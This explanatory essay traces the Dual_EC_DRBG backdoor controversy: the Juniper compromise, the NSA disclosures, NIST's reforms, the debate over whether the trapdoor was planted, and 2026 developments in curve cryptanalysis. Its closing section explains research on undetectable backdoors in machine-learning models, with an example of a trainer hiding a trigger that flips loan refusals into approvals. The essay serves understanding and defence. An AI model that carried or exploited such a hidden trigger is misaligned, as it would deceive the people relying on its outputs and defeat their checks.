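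Juniper first responded by restoring its original Q. This shut out the intruder but left the bug in place, so anyone who knew d for that Q could read the traffic again. Juniper didn't commit to removing Dual_EC_DRBG until after the press had covered the researchers' findings, when it promised to do so in the first half of 2016.

It is an open question whether anyone knew this d. Juniper has never explained how it generated its Q, and Checkoway and colleagues found no sign that it had followed the verifiable procedure in NIST's appendix. That procedure might also have hindered the intruder, who would have had to tamper with both the constants and the procedure's built-in check of the points.

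### A backdoor meant for one party

The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that only it can exploit. A trapdoor that works only for the holder of d seems to qualify. In the Juniper case, the intruder replaced Q, which made the old d useless on the altered devices and gave the same power to whoever held the new d. This didn't require stealing the original secret, which is the usual worry about such schemes. If an intelligence agency had been reading this traffic with the original d, it would have lost its access.

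Dual_EC_DRBG may well have played no part in how the intruder got into Juniper's network, but it helped them considerably afterwards. A defender of such schemes could argue that an intruder who can edit a company's source code can plant any backdoor they like. Juniper Networks (2020) took this line when it wrote to members of Congress that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by the generator. But to build a comparable means of decryption into a sound product, the intruder would have had to make extensive changes that a reviewer might notice. In ScreenOS, changing a few constants was enough, and the result went unnoticed for more than three years. The master password was also a small change, but anyone who found it in the software could use it.

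The case therefore shows that the owner of such a trapdoor must protect Q in every copy of the product as well as keep d secret. An agency can't protect Q when its trapdoor is in another company's software. The case doesn't show that outsiders can break the trapdoor, since nobody appears to have solved the discrete logarithm problem.

### Who asked for the generator

Juniper has only partly explained why it adopted Dual_EC_DRBG. In a 2016 message, it told the security researcher Andy Isaacson that it had installed the generator because of a "customer requirement", according to Claims Journal's *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020), a reprint of a Reuters report. Juniper later confirmed to Congress that a customer had asked for it, but would not name the customer or say whether it was a US agency. According to SecurityWeek, Juniper also said that nobody involved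 in the decision still worked there.

Bloomberg identified the customer as the Department of Defense, citing a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees. They said the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to Dual_EC_DRBG, and that Juniper's engineers knew of the suspected backdoor when they added the generator. The Pentagon declined to discuss the matter.

If this is right, it explains why the generator was in ScreenOS but not why Juniper used a different Q. Knowing d for the NSA's points would not have helped an agency attack a product with other points, unless it had also supplied those or knew how Juniper had made them. In early 2021, members of Congress asked the NSA whether it had requested the generator, the different points or Extended Random, as Stephen Lynch's office announced in *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks of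 SolarWinds*. The NSA refused to answer Senator Ron Wyden's questions about its role, according to Bloomberg.

### What remains unknown about the intruder

In its 2020 letter, Juniper wrote that the intrusions were "believed to have been carried out by a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", but did not name a country. Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that investigators had blamed the Chinese government, but would not describe the evidence. Schneier (2020), in *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products*, complained of "unsubstantiated claims and innuendo" in the Reuters report.

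A year later, Bloomberg attributed the attack to a group called APT 5, which it linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. It reported that the hackers stole the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012, then returned and altered Q on a server where Juniper prepared new releases. The document remains unpublished, so outsiders can't check the attribution. China's foreign ministry rejected accusations made without conclusive evidence.

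Bloomberg's sources said that the hackers added the master password in 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in a release from April 2013. The software is better evidence of the date than anyone's recollection. It doesn't show whether the same people changed Q and added the password, but Checkoway and colleagues describe the two changes as apparently unrelated.

No one has shown that the intruder decrypted any traffic. The intruder presumably knew d for their own Q, because there is little other reason to replace Juniper's, but no one can prove this from the constants. Juniper warned in 2015 that customers could not detect whether someone had exploited the flaw, since an eavesdropper leaves no trace on the device. No victim other than Juniper had come forward by September 2021.

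The NSA may know more about the Juniper incident. In 2018 its officials told Senator Wyden's staff that the agency had written a "lessons learned" report that covered it. When Wyden's office asked for a copy, the agency said it could not find the report, his spokesman told Reuters.

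## The 2013 disclosures and the withdrawal of the standard

On 5 September 2013, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica published a joint investigation into how the NSA defeats encryption. Within five days, NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, which most cryptographers had dismissed six years earlier. NIST did not formally remove the generator from its standard until June 2015.

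### What the newspapers reported

The *Guardian* obtained the documents from Snowden and shared more than 50,000 of them with its partners. In *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, Ball, Borger and colleagues described a highly classified programme called Bullrun, which covered the agency's abilities to read encrypted traffic. Only a few top analysts in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand knew the full extent of these abilities. Besides weakening standards, the NSA built fast code-breaking computers, obtained court orders, stole keys, and hacked into computers to copy messages before encryption. In one case, an American manufacturer agreed to put a backdoor into hardware that a foreign target had ordered.

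The newspapers published only a few of the documents. The most relevant is the NSA's *Computer Network Operations SIGINT Enabling* (2013), a three-page extract from the 2013 intelligence budget request. The SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling Project worked with American and foreign technology companies, sometimes covertly, to make their products easier for the agency to exploit. The project cost $298.6 million in 2011 and $275.4 million in 2012, and the NSA asked for $254.9 million for 2013.

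Two of the listed uses of this money relate to Dual_EC_DRBG. One is to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems", and the other is to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". The NSA wanted weaknesses that only it would know about: "To the consumer and other adversaries, however, the systems' security remains intact."

The published extract shows that the NSA had a budget for weakening commercial encryption and influencing standards. It doesn't mention NIST, ISO, RSA or any random-number generator, and its budget figures start five years after NIST published the generator. The editors blacked out some details before publication. The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016) revisited one of these redactions and reported that the NSA had targeted the two leading encryption chips.

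The link to NIST's standard comes from other memos, which the newspapers described but did not publish. Ball and colleagues wrote that these memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA engineered the "fatal weakness" that two Microsoft cryptographers discovered in 2007. They added that the agency wrote the standard, pushed it aggressively on ISO, and privately called this effort "a challenge in finesse". They quoted one sentence in full: "Eventually, N.S.A. became the sole editor." Neither quotation from the memos mentions a weakness, so readers have only the reporters' cautious summary on that point.

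The *Guardian*'s version used firmer wording. In *Revealed*, Ball, Borger and Greenwald (2013) wrote that a secret document had "confirmed for the first time" that the NSA was introducing weaknesses into standards. But they went on to describe covert work to get the agency's version of a NIST draft approved for worldwide use in 2006. An agency can write a standard without sabotaging it, so this account does not by itself confirm that the NSA weakened one.

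The newspapers reported that ISO adopted the standard after NIST did, but ISO had published its version with Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005, some months before NIST published its own. Bernstein and colleagues presume that "a challenge in finesse" referred to 2003, when the US delegation persuaded ISO to replace its own draft.

None of the three news organizations named Dual_EC_DRBG that day. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, note that the *New York Times* first named it on 10 September. The earlier description had already left little doubt, because the two Microsoft cryptographers it mentioned could only be Shumow and Ferguson. The identification is therefore secure, even though no published NSA document contains both the generator's name and an admission.

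The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied on 6 September that the intelligence agencies would not be doing their job if they did not try to counter their adversaries' encryption. It complained that the stories had revealed classified details, but it did not mention standards.

### NIST advises against its own generator

On 10 September NIST said that it would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard. This did not answer the question raised by the reports, which was about the NSA's intentions.

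In a bulletin, NIST (2013) "strongly" recommended against using Dual_EC_DRBG until the security concerns were resolved. It reissued SP 800-90A as a draft and invited comments until 6 November. It also reopened two companion drafts for comment, one on sources of randomness and the other on building complete generators, although it had not changed either since their last public review.

NIST acknowledged in the bulletin that the standard did not explain where the default points came from. But it identified the main technical source of the text only as "the Federal government", without mentioning the NSA. It also wrote that it had initially addressed the concern by including a method for generating other points, but did not mention the validation rule that had made this method nearly useless.

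Nine days later, on 19 September, RSA acted on the advice and told customers to stop using the generator in BSAFE and another product, Data Protection Manager. Coviello, its chairman, later said that RSA had stopped after NIST issued its guidance, as SecurityWeek (2014) reported. As a company that sold to the government, RSA evidently gave NIST's opinion more weight than an attack published six years earlier.

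In December 2013, a review group that President Obama had appointed to examine the NSA's conduct recommended that the government "fully support and not undermine efforts to create encryption standards". The recommendation was not binding, and it did not settle what had happened with Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Removal from the standard

Several commenters on the reopened draft asked NIST to drop the generator. NIST could have kept it and used the method in the appendix to generate new points. On its history page for the standard, NIST acknowledges that this might have addressed the concern, but says the public no longer had confidence in the algorithm. Even with a new Q, the generator would still have been slow and biased, and by 2014 few people wanted it.

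NIST published a draft of the standard without Dual_EC_DRBG on 21 April 2014. It planned no transition period, so products would lose approval for the generator as soon as the final version appeared. NIST told vendors to switch to another generator before then, and advised federal agencies to ask their suppliers whether any product relied on Dual_EC_DRBG. Most of the validated products already contained another generator, so in many cases the supplier could switch by changing a setting.

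A further draft followed in November 2014. NIST published the final text, Revision 1, on 24 June 2015, 21 months after advising against using the generator. Until then, the January 2012 version, which included Dual_EC_DRBG, formally remained in force. In its press release, which Project Bullrun quotes, NIST attributed the controversy to "concerns that it might contain a weakness that attackers could exploit", but did not say that anyone had planted a weakness.

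NIST could withdraw only its own document. It had noted in the 2013 bulletin that the ANSI standard contained the same algorithm, but ANSI's committee and ISO each had to amend their standards through their own procedures.

### The outside review

NIST began to review how it develops standards in November 2013. The following February its director, Patrick Gallagher, asked the agency's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to bring in outside experts. The committee chose seven: Felten, Lipner, Preneel, the MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest, Vint Cerf of Google, and executives from Visa and ANSI. Federal law on advisory committees barred the seven from writing a joint report, so each submitted a separate one, and the committee drew its own conclusions in July 2014.

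The experts could examine NIST's conduct much more closely than the NSA's, so they could explain why NIST accepted the generator but had little evidence about why the NSA offered it. Their brief excluded other organizations' procedures. NIST could not release its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had reviewed it, and the NSA sent nobody to the main meeting in May. NIST had not held a formal investigation. It had only done a technical review and examined how it had developed the document.

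NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology concluded that NIST may ask for the NSA's advice but must be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted". To do this, the committee said, NIST needed more technical staff and more help from outside researchers. A 2002 law required NIST to consult the NSA, so that agencies would coordinate and NIST would not issue conflicting standards. The committee urged NIST's management to review this requirement and to request changes wherever it kept NIST from developing the best standards. Representative Grayson had already proposed an amendment to repeal the requirement.

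Rivest wanted stricter limits. He wrote in his individual report, which Kostyuk and Landau quote, that NIST should rely much less on the NSA's expertise and that all communications between the two agencies about standards should be in writing and on the public record.

Kostyuk and Landau trace the failure to NIST's assumption that the NSA would not act as an adversary, even though the two agencies had clashed over cryptographic standards in the 1990s. They also report that NIST had only four cryptographers on staff when it approved the generator. The small staff helps explain the assumption. The four were drafting a long standard and lacked expertise in elliptic curves, so they could hardly have checked everything the NSA gave them and had a strong incentive to believe it was sound.

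In February 2014, NIST published a draft account of its procedures, in which it wrote that it "works closely" with the NSA. Landau asked in a public comment what this meant. The NSA might supply an algorithm, check other people's algorithms, or promote its own, as it had with Dual_EC_DRBG. Each of these roles calls for different safeguards. A coalition of civil-society groups wanted NIST to disclose every change it made to a standard at the NSA's request. If NIST had kept a record of those changes, the record would show whether the NSA asked for the extra step, added in March 2007, that made the trapdoor easier to use.

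The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, asked NIST to document the reason for every critical parameter. It also asked whether NIST trained its staff to recognize attempts to subvert a standard.

### What NIST changed

NIST told the reviewers in May 2014 that it now required each standard to acknowledge all NSA contributions and authorship. It published its revised procedures in 2016. The table matches the failures in the Dual_EC_DRBG case with the changes that Kostyuk and Landau and the visiting committee describe.

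| Failure | NIST's response |
|---|---|
| The title page named only NIST's authors | Standards must acknowledge the NSA's contributions and authorship |
| NIST published the generator without fixing the bias that outsiders had reported | NIST encourages researchers to report weaknesses in its published standards |
| The NSA's answer about the points stayed inside the ANSI group | NIST promises interested parties "essential information" throughout development |
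| NIST could not judge the NSA's design itself | NIST more than tripled its number of cryptographers by 2019 |
| Nobody explained the constants | NIST's published principles contain no specific rule on constants |

The authorship rule is the easiest to enforce, because a later leak or document request could expose a false or missing credit. Under this rule, readers in 2006 would have known that an intelligence agency had supplied the unexplained points. But an acknowledgement doesn't reveal what the NSA asked for or what NIST refused, and one commenter on the 2014 draft warned that "informal channels are a way to breach transparency". The rule is therefore much weaker than Rivest's proposal.

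The promise of essential information is broad enough to cover the origin of constants. But NIST decides what is essential, and if its staff think a trapdoor is unlikely, as they did in 2005, they might leave out the same facts again. Lipner's proposed ban on unexplained constants would not depend on their judgement.

The larger staff also means that NIST can now question a design instead of taking the NSA's word for it. NIST hosts five or six guest researchers in cryptography each year, some funded by foreign governments. Kostyuk and Landau think this strengthens international trust in NIST's work.

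The visiting committee also encouraged NIST to develop standards through open competitions. NIST had already done this successfully for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the block cipher that now protects most internet traffic. It invited designs from anyone, held public conferences on them, and let researchers try to break them. NIST's staff had worried beforehand about what to do if the NSA submitted the best design, or privately warned them of a classified flaw in somebody else's. Neither happened, and none of the five finalists had a known security flaw. Dual_EC_DRBG, by contrast, had no rival design based on elliptic curves, and nobody publicly defended the choice of points.

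### Trust in NIST and in the NSA

NIST kept its leading role after the disclosures. Kostyuk and Landau found in 2022 that no credible alternative had emerged, although the disclosures had made some governments and companies more eager to write their own standards. Much of the world still looked to NIST for the next generation of algorithms, including some meant to withstand quantum computers. Kostyuk and Landau attribute this to NIST's quick response, the goodwill it had earned with AES, and the lack of competitors. An earlier European project, NESSIE, had evaluated new algorithms in much the same way, but it was a three-year research programme and never aimed to replace NIST.

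Continued use of NIST's standards is weak evidence of trust in NIST. A company that distrusts NIST may still adopt its standards because its customers require them and nobody else offers a comparable set.

The NSA's reputation suffered more visibly. The United States had proposed two NSA-designed ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, to ISO. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, suspected the NSA of promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. ISO's encryption group dropped the proposal in 2018, although nobody had published an attack that broke either cipher in full. NIST had kept Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007 because critics could not prove that anyone held the secret. This time, critics expected the NSA to dispel their doubts, and it failed to do so. If the ciphers were sound, ISO lost two useful designs because of the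 agency's record.

People also remained suspicious of older NSA work. In 2014 NIST had to tell its reviewers that it didn't know how many strings the NSA had tried when it generated the NIST curves. The origin of those strings remained unexplained until 2026.

Cryptographers still pay attention to the NSA's warnings even though they distrust its designs. Valsorda, for example, took the agency's notice of December 2026 as a warning about 256-bit curves. It is reasonable to take such a warning seriously while refusing the agency's algorithms, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary upgrade, whereas a planted trapdoor could expose everything users encrypt.

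## Whether the backdoor was planted

Nobody can tell from P and Q whether their designer knew d, so the case against the NSA rests on what people did and wrote. The strongest version comes from Bernstein and colleagues, who think the available documents and news stories "strongly suggest" a coordinated attack on everyone who relies on standard random-number generators. In their account, the agency's campaign produced a generator with a secret backdoor and evaluations that made it look safer than its rivals. The agency then influenced the standards to include the generator and make it easier to exploit, and paid software developers to implement it.

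The argument needs four premises:

1. The designers could have known d.
2. They made Q in a way that gave them d.
3. They kept d.
4. They acted to keep the trapdoor usable.

If the designers acted deliberately, the first three describe a planted backdoor. The fourth matters as evidence because no outsider has seen the key, and the case that the designers kept it depends largely on whether they behaved as if they had it.

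### Whether the designers could have known d

Nobody disputes that whoever chose Q could have started from a secret multiplier e and set Q = eP. The only doubt is whether the designers noticed that knowing e would give them a backdoor, a question Shumow and Ferguson left open in 2007. A designer who needed a second point might have multiplied P by a random number without considering what that number made possible. Kelsey, for example, read an email that described Q as a public key and missed the significance.

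But unlike Kelsey, the NSA's designers were experts on elliptic curves. Young and Yung had published nearly the same algebra in 1997, and two Certicom employees found the trapdoor by January 2005. The NSA also knew about verifiable generation. Valsorda explains in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* that when the agency supplied the NIST curves in the late 1990s, it followed a public standard that derived each curve by hashing a string.

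The innocent explanation is therefore most plausible for the early years. The US delegation had sent ISO the same points by the summer of 2003, and someone may have chosen them carelessly before then. By October 2004 the NSA had rejected a public method of choosing Q, and in 2005 Ferguson described the attack to the ANSI group. After that, the agency must have known about the problem.

### How they made Q

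The evidence on whether the backdoor was planted is Johnson's email describing Q as "(in essence) the public key for some random private key", and the NSA's later statement that it had generated the points in a "secure, classified way". Bernstein and colleagues add that multiplying P by a random number is the simplest way to generate Q.

That last point also supports an innocent explanation. Any elliptic-curve software can generate a key pair, while hashing a string to a point takes some extra code. An honest designer in a hurry would probably have used the key-pair routine and created e without wanting it. "Secure, classified" could also describe equipment that makes keys and releases only the public half, in which case e might have existed briefly inside a machine without anyone seeing it.

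Johnson is also an indirect witness, since he worked for Entrust, not the NSA. But the NSA has never given another account of how it made the points, so it's likely that somebody, or some machine, started from e. This is weak evidence of intent, because either an honest or a dishonest designer could have done it.

### Whether they kept the key

No published document mentions the key, and no one has shown that the NSA used it to read a particular message. The closest thing to direct evidence is a set of classified memos. Newspapers reported in September 2013 that the memos appeared to confirm that the agency engineered the weakness. If that description is accurate, it also supports the claim that the NSA had the key, since an agency has no reason to engineer a weakness it can't use. But the reporters may have combined the agency's boasts about controlling a standard with what Shumow and Ferguson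 had found, and only the text of the memos could rule that out.

The NSA's signals intelligence staff would have wanted to keep e, but its information assurance staff had a good reason to destroy it. The agency planned to use the generator itself with these same points, so anyone who stole e could have attacked American systems. Still, the NSA guards many keys whose theft would be a disaster, so it may have thought it could keep e safe too.

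Destroying e would also have been an odd choice for an honest agency. If it didn't want the key, it could have hashed a published string without asking anyone to trust it. Bernstein and colleagues write, "An honest designer would not have kept the key," but they add that a generator shouldn't have such a key in the first place.

### Whether they kept the trapdoor usable

This premise has the most evidence. The table lists the main acts that sources attribute to the NSA, the best innocent explanation for each, and the remaining difficulty with that explanation.

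| Act | Innocent reading | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Told Johnson not to discuss a public method of choosing Q | Secrecy was a habit, and the points may already have been in use | Banning discussion did nothing for existing devices |
| Asked NIST to let its points pass validation | The Defense Department and a vendor already used them | Little, since the request fits either story |
| Asserted that the generator need not drop more bits | The bias did little practical harm, and shorter output is slower | The generator was already so slow that speed was a weak reason |
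| Paid RSA to make the generator its default, according to Reuters | The government needed suppliers to support it | An optional setting would have met that need |
| Co-wrote the Extended Random proposal | The Defense Department wanted longer random values | The stated rule had no clear cryptographic benefit |

Two other events belong in the table only if the NSA was responsible for them, which nobody has shown. One is the validation rule that discouraged companies from replacing Q. The other is the update step added in March 2007, which restored the attack for many programs that supplied additional input.

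The five acts are not independent evidence that the agency held d. Suppose each was twice as likely if the agency held d as if it didn't. If they were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32. But an agency that simply wanted its own generator in the products it bought would also have asked for validation, paid suppliers and resisted changes to the design. If that motive explains most of the list, the five acts together are little stronger evidence than one.

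The ban on discussion and the default setting in BSAFE are the hardest to explain this way, because the NSA could have used its own generator without either. Both make sense if the agency wanted other people to use the generator with the agency's Q.

### The defence from Richard George

George, the former NSA technical director, gave the fullest public defence in his May 2014 talk, which Bernstein and colleagues quote. "We were gonna use the Dual Elliptic Curve randomizer," he said. He wanted it in the standard so that the agency could use it. He had assured the drafters that "nobody else is gonna use it, because it looks ugly, it's really slow".

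His strongest point is that the NSA was willing to let others choose their own parameters. An agency that wanted to spy on everyone else's generators would have been foolish to invite people to replace the constant that made spying possible. Kelsey's record of the NSA's answer to the ANSI group contains the same offer, so he didn't invent it afterwards.

However, the agency would have lost little by making the offer. Ferguson had already warned of a possible backdoor, so refusing would have looked like an admission, and most companies use whatever constants a standard provides.

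George's prediction that nobody else would use the generator is also hard to reconcile with the RSA contract, if Reuters described it correctly. RSA made the generator its default while George was in his post, but he may not have known why. He worked on protecting American systems, whereas the project that paid to weaken commercial encryption served signals intelligence. He could be honestly describing what his side of the agency wanted, while another part of the agency kept the key.

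He also doesn't explain, in the passages quoted, why the NSA wanted such a generator for itself. It may have wanted one that didn't depend on hash functions or block ciphers, in case someone broke those. But Johnson had promoted the generator to the public as offering "increased assurance", while George recalled it as something nobody else would have reason to use.

Checkoway and colleagues had already met George's challenge to carry out the attack with their own parameters. They had to rig the generators they attacked, because no outsider knows d for the NSA's points. The algebra is the same for every Q, so their experiment shows that someone with d could have attacked real products, but it cannot show that anyone has d.

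Michael Wertheimer, another NSA official, was more apologetic. The headline of a January 2015 Ars Technica report, linked by the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023), describes an NSA official as calling support for the generator "regrettable". That word concedes a mistake but not a backdoor. The agency could well regret defending a generator that cost it so much trust even if it never had d, and if it did, it could express the same regret without revealing that it had d.

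### Why choose such an obvious trapdoor?

Schneier raised this objection in 2007. A capable spy agency, one might think, would have hidden its work better.

One reply to the objection that the backdoor was too obvious to be deliberate is that people could see a possible trapdoor without being able to use it. If the NSA wanted a weakness that only it could exploit, it needed something like a public key in the design, and the two elliptic-curve points had to appear in the specification. It could keep d, the number relating the points, secret, but it could not hide the possibility that someone knew d. A subtler flaw might have escaped notice for longer, but anyone who found it could have used it too.

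The trapdoor was obvious to specialists, but they didn't choose the default settings in products such as BSAFE, which also answers part of the objection.

Valsorda points out that the design "immediately stuck out like a sore thumb" and that developers had to be paid to implement it, which suggests to him that the NSA isn't very good at backdoors. The objection therefore assumes skill that the agency may not have had. It counts somewhat against a long and careful plan, but much less against somebody seeing an opportunity and taking it.

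### The NIST curve seeds

The NSA had supplied NIST with other unexplained constants, which turned out to be innocent. The strings, or seeds, behind the NIST curves came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, recounts that Bernstein emailed Solinas in September 2014 to ask where they came from. Solinas replied that he had hashed a humorous English message but could no longer remember the wording. Anthropic quotes one recollection that it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

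Solinas died in early 2023. That October, Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the original phrases. In October 2026, Anthropic used its AI model, Claude, to discover that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number function started from the computer's clock, not from phrases. The function produced one byte at a time, and the program tried each run of 20 bytes as a seed until it got a valid curve. In Valsorda's reconstruction, the clock for P-256 read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd that the program tried.

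This leaves very little room for a hidden weakness in the curves. In 2017 Bernstein and Lange described how someone choosing among about 10²¹ seeds (70 bits of freedom) might have reached a hypothetical class of weak curves. Valsorda calculates that the clock-based method allowed "barely 30 bits". Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and 16 candidates for each second gives about a billion options. Trying a billion curves would help only if at least about one in a billion were weak. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had already argued that researchers would have discovered any class of weak curves large enough for the NSA to exploit through the seeds.

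Nobody knows why the program skipped some valid seeds, such as the 876th for P-256. Valsorda suggests that the program may have used the same random numbers to check its candidates and so skipped some, or that a bug wrongly rejected half of them, but neither guess fits perfectly. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, also lists one seed from another family of curves and most of the base points as unexplained. Dual_EC_DRBG uses its curve's base point as P, but this adds nothing to the suspicion, because control over Q alone was enough to create the trapdoor.

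The discovery weakens one argument against Q. Before October 2026, critics could say that the NSA habitually supplied constants it wouldn't explain, and treat each case as support for the other. But in the case of the curves, the agency's staff had only kept poor records, so people who inferred guilt from silence alone were wrong there and could be wrong about Q.

But it does not clear Q, because the two kinds of constant work differently. As Valsorda notes, curve seeds are "just hash inputs", not keys. Knowing how Solinas produced the seed for P-256 does not help anyone attack people who use the curve. Q has no published seed, and if its designer produced it by multiplying P by a secret number, that number is the key. The NSA also blocked a more transparent way to generate Q, and there is no record of it doing the same for the curves. In the same post where he exonerates the curves, Cook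 states as a fact that the NSA put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG.

### The advisory of December 2026

For most of the generator's history, outsiders could not compute d, so the question of what it looks like was academic. Quantum computers may change that. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. These algorithms rely on different mathematics from elliptic curves and RSA, the other widely used public-key system.

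Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices gave the reason the same day. AI companies had told the government of discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The offices did not name the systems, but said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

Valsorda thinks the advisory identifies them indirectly. The NSA told operators to look for certain algorithms in their systems, particularly those its earlier guidance had not approved. Its examples include P-256 and every other elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521, as well as other systems that mostly use curves of about 256 bits. RSA isn't among them. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He expects the attack to run on ordinary computers, since the agencies announced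 no progress in building quantum ones. He thinks the phrase "immediate and widespread" allows for an attack that already works but that few organizations can afford.

Ryan Hurst, who has also worked on such migrations, read the same list "with less confidence". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with long keys, so he would expect the same choices in a new advisory whether or not anyone had found an attack. He suspects the urgency has a simpler explanation, which is that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how many years it takes to replace its equipment. He accepts that Valsorda may be right about the curves, and the two agree on what organizations should do.

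On the wording alone, Hurst has the better argument, because a list that repeats old policy is weak evidence of a new attack. Events over the next three days made Valsorda's conclusion more likely without confirming it. On 3 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. These authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site that still depends on such a key. Google had no need to disrupt websites just to follow a government purchasing policy. But it also recommended that the replacements comply with the NSA's earlier guidance, so it may have been acting on the advisory rather than on separate knowledge of an attack.

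Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and warned more broadly that people should assume the problem affects "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Other experts told Geller that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

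On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement that partly answered the question. While testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that online security relies on. These flaws lie in "the underlying mathematics", not in anyone's software. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods, but they are bringing forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. Hurst's explanation is therefore incomplete, since specific discoveries were behind the warning. The companies named no algorithm, so it is still unclear whether the discoveries concern P-256, RSA or both.

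If P-256 is among the weak curves, Dual_EC_DRBG is an unusually good target, because a single discrete logarithm would give d for every product that used the default P-256 points. An attack that takes too much computation to use against ordinary websites might still be worth running once on Q. How much weaker the curve would have to be depends on the attack, and no outsider can yet estimate how much computation that attack would take.

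### What a recovered d would prove

Anyone who computed d could decrypt old recordings. They could also calculate e from d and look for signs of how the designer chose e.

The value of e would most likely look random, which would not settle whether the backdoor was planted. Every possible Q corresponds to exactly one e, so both would look random whether the designer picked e at random and computed Q from it or generated Q by hashing a string. The same holds for d.

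A pattern would be much more informative. The number might be very small, the hash of a phrase, or the output of a clock-based function like the one Solinas used. Investigators should examine both d and e, because a pattern in one would usually not be visible in the other. If e were 1,000,003, d would be an enormous number with no obvious structure.

A match would be very unlikely to occur by chance. If the designer had produced Q by hashing and investigators tried a trillion simple recipes (about 2⁴⁰), the chance that any of them would match e is about 2⁴⁰ divided by 2²⁵⁶, or 2⁻²¹⁶. Investigators could also check whether the same recipe explains the standard's separate Qs for P-384 and P-521. A match would show beyond reasonable doubt that the designer started from e, which is the second premise.

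Outsiders can test some recipes without breaking P-256. To check the clock idea, they could run the function with each second from the start of 1997 to the end of 2003 as a starting value, about 220 million in all, then multiply P by each result and compare the answer with Q. A desktop computer could do this in a day or so for one version of the recipe.

A pattern in e would make a deliberate plan less likely, because anyone who guessed the pattern could use the trapdoor. A designer who wanted it for the NSA alone should have picked e at random. A simple e would suggest that the designer needed a point and gave no thought to the key. But a designer who remembered the pattern could have rebuilt the key at any time, even after deleting it.

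Neither result would show that anyone kept the key, because the key is the same number whether the designer kept it, destroyed it or never knew it.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Until now, publishing d would have proved that somebody had kept it, because no outsider could compute it. Once discrete logarithms on P-256 become feasible, publishing d will no longer prove this, because an outsider could have computed it recently. A leaker would then need an old record of d whose date others could check. The weaknesses found in 2026 may already cast doubt on any d published from now on.

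The best evidence would be the full text of the memos that reporters summarized in 2013. A statement by NSA staff that they could predict the generator's output would establish that the agency had the key. If the staff wrote only about winning control of the standard, the case would lose its most direct support and depend mainly on the agency's conduct.

The NSA could also release its own records of how it made Q. A string that hashes to Q under a standard procedure would be strong evidence that the agency did not plant a backdoor. The agency could not easily invent such a string now, because finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible even for someone who can compute discrete logarithms. A record showing that it had destroyed e would be less convincing, since readers would have to trust that no copy survived.

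Testimony about how the NSA chose Q would help, but the account of the curve seeds shows that testimony can be wrong. Solinas had no evident reason to mislead Bernstein about the humorous phrase, yet he was wrong. George was speaking in 2014 about decisions made around a decade earlier. Anyone recalling the choice of Q now would be going back more than twenty years, and would need documents from the time to support their account.

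## Machine-learning backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Examining P and Q cannot show whether their designer kept a secret number. A trained machine-learning model, which may contain billions of numbers that no person chose, can raise the same doubt. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test will find. The result covers practically every kind of model when testers can only run the model, but only two simple kinds when they can read all of it.

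### A bank outsources its loan decisions

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Training can take a lot of computing power and expertise, so many organizations pay someone else to do it.

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier takes the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs a decision to approve or refuse. The bank holds back some labelled applications, runs the finished classifier on them and counts the mistakes. Snoogle would find it hard to cheat on this test, but the test covers only the kinds of application the bank usually sees. If the classifier misbehaves on one application in a trillion, a test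 on 10,000 applications has about one chance in a hundred million of revealing it.

A dishonest Snoogle can decide which rare applications those are. It builds the classifier so that a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, turns a refusal into an approval. It can sell these changes to applicants. The change is the trigger, and the secret Snoogle uses to compute the change is the backdoor key.

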